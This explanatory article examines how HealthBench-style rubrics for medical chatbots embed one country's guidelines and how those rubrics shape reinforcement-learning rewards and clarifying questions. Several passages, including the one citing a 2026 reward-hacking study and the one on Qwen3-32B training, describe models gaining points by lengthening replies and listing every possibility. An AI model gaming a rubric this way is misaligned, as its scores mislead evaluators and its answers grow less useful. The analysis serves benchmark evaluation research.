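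The criteria can also be too general to detect a wrong threshold. In one worked example, a 50-year-old man has a blood pressure of 142/89, and his weight is given in pounds, which suggests that he is American. DR. INFO, Ravichandran and colleagues' assistant, called the reading slightly elevated and advised lifestyle changes to prevent progression to hypertension. But the American guideline classifies a systolic pressure of 142 as stage 2 hypertension. The reply still got 10 points out of 10 because the example has only two criteria, one for being correct, safe and complete and one for following the requested format. A grader without the threshold in front of them can easily pass such a reply.

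### A rubric for 134/84

An invented rubric for "My blood pressure was 134/84. Is that high?" shows how much depends on the wording and the points:

- +8: asks which country the user lives in, or gives the thresholds by country
- +5: advises repeat readings
- +4: explains the result clearly
- −6: presents one country's threshold as universal

The positive points add up to 17. The table shows the scores of five replies under this rubric and under a stricter version in which a reply earns the 8 points only by asking a question.

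| Reply | Question or list earns 8 | Only a question earns 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the country, advises repeat readings, explains clearly | 17/17 | 17/17 |
| Gives the American and English thresholds, advises repeat readings, explains clearly | 17/17 | 9/17 |
| Gives the American answer, says it is American, advises repeat readings, explains clearly | 9/17 | 9/17 |
| Asks "Which country do you live in?" and nothing else | 8/17 | 8/17 |
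| Presents the American threshold as universal, advises repeat readings, explains clearly | 3/17 | 3/17 |

Under the first version, the reply that lists both thresholds ties for first place. Under the second, it scores the same as a reply that gives only the American answer and labels it, and only one point more than a reply that just asks a question. A user in Leeds would find the list far more useful than either of those replies. The stricter wording of the second version suits a test of whether models ask, but it is a poor measure of how helpful their replies are.

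A rubric that rewards asking but doesn't penalise silently assuming a country can still favour the model that assumes. Without the penalty, the confident American answer would score 9 and beat the response that only asks a question, because advice on repeat readings and a clear explanation together earn more points than asking.

A reply that only asks which country the user is in scores 8/17, partly because HealthBench grades a single reply. If the user answers "England" and the model then gives the right advice, that second reply isn't graded. The score also doesn't account for the inconvenience of the extra turn. A fair test of asking would have to continue the conversation.

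Once the user has said where they live, a rubric should give no points for asking. Suppose the message begins "I live in Leeds" but the rubric stays the same. A model could reply that 134/84 is below the threshold for high blood pressure and advise another reading within five years. That is correct in England and earns 9 points for the advice and the explanation. But the reply gives one threshold without naming the country, so a strict grader might apply the penalty and reduce the score to 3. A model that asked where the user lives anyway would get 8.

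The first criterion should therefore change with the message. For the user in Leeds, a reply should earn the 8 points for saying that the reading is below NICE's threshold, and the penalty should apply to using another country's threshold. The correct reply would then score 17/17, and a reply that needlessly asks for the country would score 0. A test writer could also subtract points for asking, since the model has overlooked something the user just wrote.

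### Using the score to train a model

Ye and colleagues used HealthBench rubrics to train Qwen3-32B, an open model, by reinforcement learning on 4,000 conversations. For each conversation, the model wrote four replies, and a grader scored each one with HealthBench's formula. The method subtracts the group's mean score from each reply's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes replies that scored above the mean more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

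So how strongly training encourages asking depends on the other replies in the group. Suppose that, under the first version of the invented rubric, a complete reply scores 17, a bare question scores 8, and two silent American answers score 3 each. The mean is 7.75, so the bare question is barely above it and training hardly encourages it. If the complete reply were replaced by a third silent American answer, the mean would be 4.25, and training would strongly encourage the bare question.

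If all four replies assume the United States without saying so, they all score 3 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This could happen often. If each reply to every prompt had an 8.0% chance of including a clarifying question, the untuned chatbot's average rate in Google's study, a group of four would include at least one such question only 28% of the time, and it might not be about the country.

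Clipping negative scores to zero can also remove the penalty. Ye and colleagues do this before comparing replies. A reply that explains clearly but presents the American threshold as universal gets 4 − 6 = −2 points, which becomes 0. Training would then discourage that reply no more than one that earned nothing.

### Whether trained models ask more

Training on the rubrics raised Qwen3-32B's score on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations that Ye and colleagues kept out of training, from 0.147 to 0.500. GPT-5 scored 0.462. In the best run, the model graded its own replies during training, which is risky because weaker graders tend to give higher scores. Before training, Qwen3-32B's replies scored 0.288 when it graded them itself but 0.147 when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 also gave the final score of 0.500, so inflated self-grading can't explain the improvement.

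Context awareness was among the axes that improved most, but the model may only have made better use of facts already in the conversation, without asking more questions. Replies grew longer during training until they reached the maximum length, and a longer reply can cover several possibilities without asking about any of them. Communication quality fell as replies became less concise and harder to read. If the trained model does ask more, its questions may come at the end of long replies, where participants in the Google interviews often overlooked them.

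HealthBench's criteria favor long replies. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 76.1% of them describe something a reply should include, and only 22.5% something it should leave out. A model that added the American, British and Japanese thresholds to every blood pressure answer would seldom lose points, even when the user has said where they live.

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions. They took exam questions, including medical ones, and removed or made vague the facts that decide the answer. In their example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. A rubric lists the missing facts. A second language model plays the user and reveals only what the tested model asks for, so a good question can improve the final answer.

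Their reward for each turn is simple:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before asking for the missing facts | −2.0 |
| Asks, but about none of the missing facts | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing facts | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the final turn | +1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the final turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the final turn | −2.0 |

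In the blood pressure case, the country could be the only missing fact. A model that asked for it and then answered correctly would get 1.0 for each turn. One that asked about salt would lose 0.8, and one that silently gave the American answer would lose 2.0. But a model that gave both countries' thresholds straight away would also lose 2.0, because it answered instead of asking. This reward has the same weakness as the stricter version of the invented rubric.

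Zhao and colleagues report that training made the model more accurate, more efficient in its interactions and better at meeting the rubric. On questions with missing facts, the rubric requires the model to get all of those facts from the user before answering, so the model evidently became better at asking for them. Their redundant questioning rate counts conversations in which a model keeps asking after it has all the facts, but not those in which it asks a needless question about a message that was complete from the start. To cover that case, they measure how often a model directly answers the clear tasks in an existing set of clear and vague ones.

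Learning when to ask for the country could be harder than learning when to ask for the missing facts in these exam questions. The training questions described all omit something or contain a false claim, so the model should never answer them immediately. A model trained only on messages that omit the country might learn to ask everyone for it. It would also need examples where it doesn't have to ask, such as a 60-year-old who is due for bowel screening in both Ohio and Leeds, or a message that already names the user's city.

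Other researchers also use HealthBench for training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains four Qwen3 models on 4,000 of its conversations and tests them on the other 1,000. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts with the doctors' criteria and points as its rubrics and adapts them during training. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses conversations from a subset that keeps only criteria on which doctors strongly agreed, such as when to refer someone to emergency care. Such criteria are probably safer for training than criteria about a drug or a threshold, because they are less likely to depend on the country.

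### Good answers for Indian women that lost marks

A criterion that assumes a country can penalise a model for giving good local advice. Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025) found this in *Beyond the Rubric* when they tested Myna Bolo, a sexual and reproductive health chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. They selected 637 HealthBench conversations on the subject and used the 330 that consist of a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 of these and declined some of the others because they named places outside its knowledge base, such as Egypt or Germany.

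HealthBench's grader consistently gave low scores to answers from the chatbot Myna Bolo, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly. Two of the researchers, both native Hindi speakers, looked for the reasons. When asked which fish are safe to eat in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu and katla, and lost marks because the rubric was based on fish sold in the United States. When a user asked what it costs to have a contraceptive coil fitted, the chatbot explained that government hospitals do it free and gave a pharmacy price in rupees. The criterion required American insurance coverage and a price range in dollars.

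A third example is less clear-cut. To "Can I breastfeed in public what are the laws?", Myna Bolo replied that no law in India forbids it and suggested a shawl for privacy. The criterion required the reply to mention American legal protections and to say that laws vary between countries. The second requirement is sensible for a general chatbot, because the message doesn't say where the user lives, and the invented rubric gives 8 points for the same behaviour. But Myna Bolo serves women in Mumbai, so the country is already known and its users don't need the extra information. Requiring a mention of American law is harder to defend for either kind of chatbot.

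Whether a model should ask for the country or cover several depends on what information the product has, but the rubric is based only on the conversation. A developer who adapts HealthBench to a local service could add a line to each prompt saying where the service operates, but would then also need to change the criteria that assume the country is unknown.

At least one lost mark was fair. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, cried every day and couldn't sleep. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. It lost the mark because the criterion required examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues object that these drugs aren't available in India without a prescription, but that is also true in the United States, so the example is weak evidence that the criterion assumes a country. The chatbot named no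 antidepressants because its developers designed it not to suggest medication.

In another case, the message was "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" The chatbot, Myna Bolo, took 48 to mean hours without asking, while the rubric was based on 48 being the woman's age and required an explanation of the years before menopause. A good reply could have listed the danger signs first and then asked what 48 meant, but a criterion that accepts only one reading gives no credit for noticing the ambiguity.

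The examples show that correct local advice can lose marks under a rubric, but Dey and colleagues don't count how many of the low scores resulted from assumptions about a country. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, and, as Bui and colleagues point out, nobody tested how well the answers served the women who would receive them.

### How much of HealthBench would need to change for Japan

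To estimate this for the whole benchmark, Hisada and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the 5,000 conversations, with their criteria, by whether they would work in Japan.

| Label | Conversations | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | 4,106 | 1,956 |
| Applicable with adjustments | 716 | 2,855 |
| Inapplicable | 133 | 189 |

82.1% of the conversations would work unchanged, but only 39.1% of the rubrics would. The questions people ask vary less between countries than the criteria for a good answer do. (The conversation counts add up to 4,955, which is 45 short of 5,000, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.)

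The numbers in the second column add up to 5,000, one for each conversation, so each label must describe a whole rubric. The paper treats them as counts of individual criteria and concludes that over 60% of criteria need work. A rubric with 11 criteria could be marked for adjustment because just one of them mentions an American helpline. If Gemini applied the labels this way, and such criteria were scattered at random, about 8% of individual criteria would be enough to affect 61% of the rubrics. No doctor checked the labels.

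The study also had GPT-4.1 answer Japanese translations of the conversations and graded the answers against the original English criteria. The overall score fell from 0.479 in English to 0.446. The largest falls were in global health, from 0.398 to 0.338, and in context-seeking, from 0.377 to 0.329. The lower scores could mean that GPT-4.1 asked less often in Japanese, that it gave advice that suited Japan but didn't match the criteria, or that its answers were simply worse. The study ran each question only once and can't separate these explanations.

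Hisada and colleagues favour the second explanation and give an example. A person newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and GPT-4.1 recommended lean meat, fish, tofu and natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans. The grader failed the answer partly for leaving out foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yoghurt, and partly for not recommending eating more protein to feel full. The criterion required that recommendation, so the answer would have lost the points in any country.

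### What changed when doctors adapted the criteria

Largely the same research group then had doctors revise the criteria for part of the benchmark, which makes the effect much easier to measure. The adapted version of the resulting benchmark, *JHealthBench-L* (November 2026), has 1,022 criteria for 79 consultations. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted the changes. A specialist then accepted, rewrote or removed each item, and two other doctors reviewed the result. The specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

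Some changes concern clinical guidelines directly. One replaced the American Heart Association's blood pressure stages with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension. Before that change, a model that gave a Japanese user the Japanese stage could have lost the points under the translated criterion.

On the 44 consultations with identical wording, the researchers graded the same replies from the 18 models under both the translated and the adapted criteria. Automated graders don't always repeat their own verdicts, and even on unchanged criteria the two verdicts differed 7.3% of the time. On criteria with modified wording, they differed 17.7% of the time. The rate was 25.5% for changes made specifically to suit Japan and 10.7% for new translations of the same content, not far above the rate for unchanged criteria.

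False penalties became less common after doctors adapted the negative criteria to Japan. Replies triggered the adapted criteria 7.1 percentage points less often than they triggered the translated originals. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 11.7 points, so the reduction could be very small.

Scoring criteria can assume countries other than the United States. One consultation about acute chest pain was originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and its translated criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number, and not to drive. Its reply scored 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under those adapted for Japan. Across all the models, none of the 54 replies met the translated criterion on calling an ambulance, which was worth 9 points, while 48 met the adapted one.

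This example is also evidence that models use language as a clue to the country. The Japanese wording of the consultation was the same in both versions, so it presumably named neither Brazil nor Japan, yet most replies gave the Japanese number. This is consistent with the weak effect of French in the Lille study, because an emergency number is much better known than a specialist society's imaging protocol.

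Despite these changes, the models' ranking stayed similar. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings, was 0.817, where 1 means identical rankings. With 18 models there are 153 pairs, so about 139 pairs kept their order and 14 swapped. The mean score rose only from 0.424 to 0.451. A stable ranking is weak evidence that criteria are valid, because a criterion that every model fails, such as the demand for a Brazilian phone number, lowers all the scores without changing the order.

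### Context awareness stayed low

Context awareness had the lowest mean score of the five axes, 0.379. Adapting the criteria to Japan didn't change that score, but it raised the mean accuracy score by 0.06, to 0.505. Foreign assumptions in the criteria therefore explain some of the models' apparent inaccuracy in Japan, but not their low context awareness scores.

Scores on this axis varied widely, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 0.674 and the weakest Japanese model at 0.209. Extra training on Japanese text raised the score of one small model, Qwen3 8B, by 0.096, and switching another to a version that reasons before answering raised that model's score by 0.099. Reinforcement learning on conversation did not significantly improve the scores of two models that had already had the Japanese training.

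As with the Qwen results, these scores can't show how often the models asked a Japanese user anything. The scores also depend on which criteria count as context awareness. When two language models re-sorted the criteria into axes, the share of positive context awareness criteria that the tested models met rose from 0.42 to 0.53.

The results also suggest that a model that replies briefly would score lower. LLM-jp 4.1 8B, a Japanese model, wrote replies less than a quarter as long as those of its predecessor's reasoning version, and scored 0.246 lower on completeness and 0.088 lower on context awareness. Only 6% to 7% of replies from the LLM-jp 4.1 models were extremely short, and only some of those were clarifying questions, so questions didn't cause the drop. But a model that learned to ask one short question and wait would face the same disadvantage on every criterion that rewards content.

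### Errors in the original criteria

About a third of the problems that the Japanese reviewers flagged came from HealthBench itself and had nothing to do with Japan. One rubric took away 8 points for telling a user what to do while waiting for the emergency services, which is good advice. Another scored replies to a breastfeeding woman who asked when to take her antidepressant. It gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses if fatigue built up, took away 10 for recommending such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first, and took away 8 for saying that changes to the schedule always require seeing a healthcare provider.

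Other rubrics count one omission twice, by rewarding a piece of advice and also penalising its absence. In the bleeding case from Ravichandran and colleagues, a reply that tells the user to call for help gains 10 points, and one that doesn't loses 10. A rubric that both rewarded asking for the country and penalised not asking would likewise double the weight of the question. In the invented example, adding a penalty of −8 for not asking would reduce the score from 3 to −5 for the answer that uses the American threshold without saying so, and from 17 to 9 for the answer that lists both thresholds. Training on such a rubric would push a model much more strongly towards asking than the rubric's author may have intended.

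Writing the criteria locally from the start avoids foreign assumptions. *ClinConsensus* did this for China, where 141 doctors built 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. But every criterion has equal weight and none carries a penalty, so using a foreign threshold lowers the score no more than leaving out a minor detail. The main score also gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria. A reply that only asked which city the patient lives in would almost certainly score zero, however much the answer depended on it.

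### When the reward punishes the correct switch

Suppose an American doctor writes a rubric for the blood pressure question that gives 8 points for identifying 134/84 as stage 1 hypertension, 5 for advising repeat readings and 4 for a clear explanation. A developer then uses the rubric to train a model on the same question from a user in Leeds. The model writes four replies, all clear and all advising repeat readings. The two that apply NICE's threshold score 9/17, and the two that apply the American one score 17/17. The mean is 13/17, so training makes the American answer more likely and the NICE answer, which is correct for this user, less likely. Over many conversations, this could train a model that sometimes switches to NICE's guideline for British users to stop switching altogether.

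The harm depends on the model giving different answers to the same question. If all four replies had followed NICE, each would have missed the same 8 points, the mean would have dropped by 8 as well, and the criterion would have had no effect on training. For the same reason, the Brazilian phone number would do little damage to a model that always gives 119 in Japanese. Google's experiment suggests that answers to many guideline questions do vary, since its models followed the local edition in some cases and not in others.

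Testing the trained model on more of HealthBench might not reveal the problem. If the training and test criteria share the same national assumptions, a model that abandons local guidelines can gain points on both. This is a prediction from how the scoring works, and confirming it would require training a model on these rubrics and measuring whether it then switches guidelines less often in cases where they differ.

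Replacing the criteria with one country's version wouldn't solve the problem for a model that serves many countries. A model trained only on Japanese criteria might learn to give Japanese advice to anyone who writes in Japanese, including someone in Leeds. Dey and colleagues propose keeping HealthBench and adding dated checks that take account of the region. For the blood pressure question, a developer could write three versions of the message, one from Ohio, one from Leeds and one that names no place. The criteria for the first two would reward the local threshold, penalise the other country's and give no points for asking. Only the criteria for the third would reward a question or a list of thresholds.
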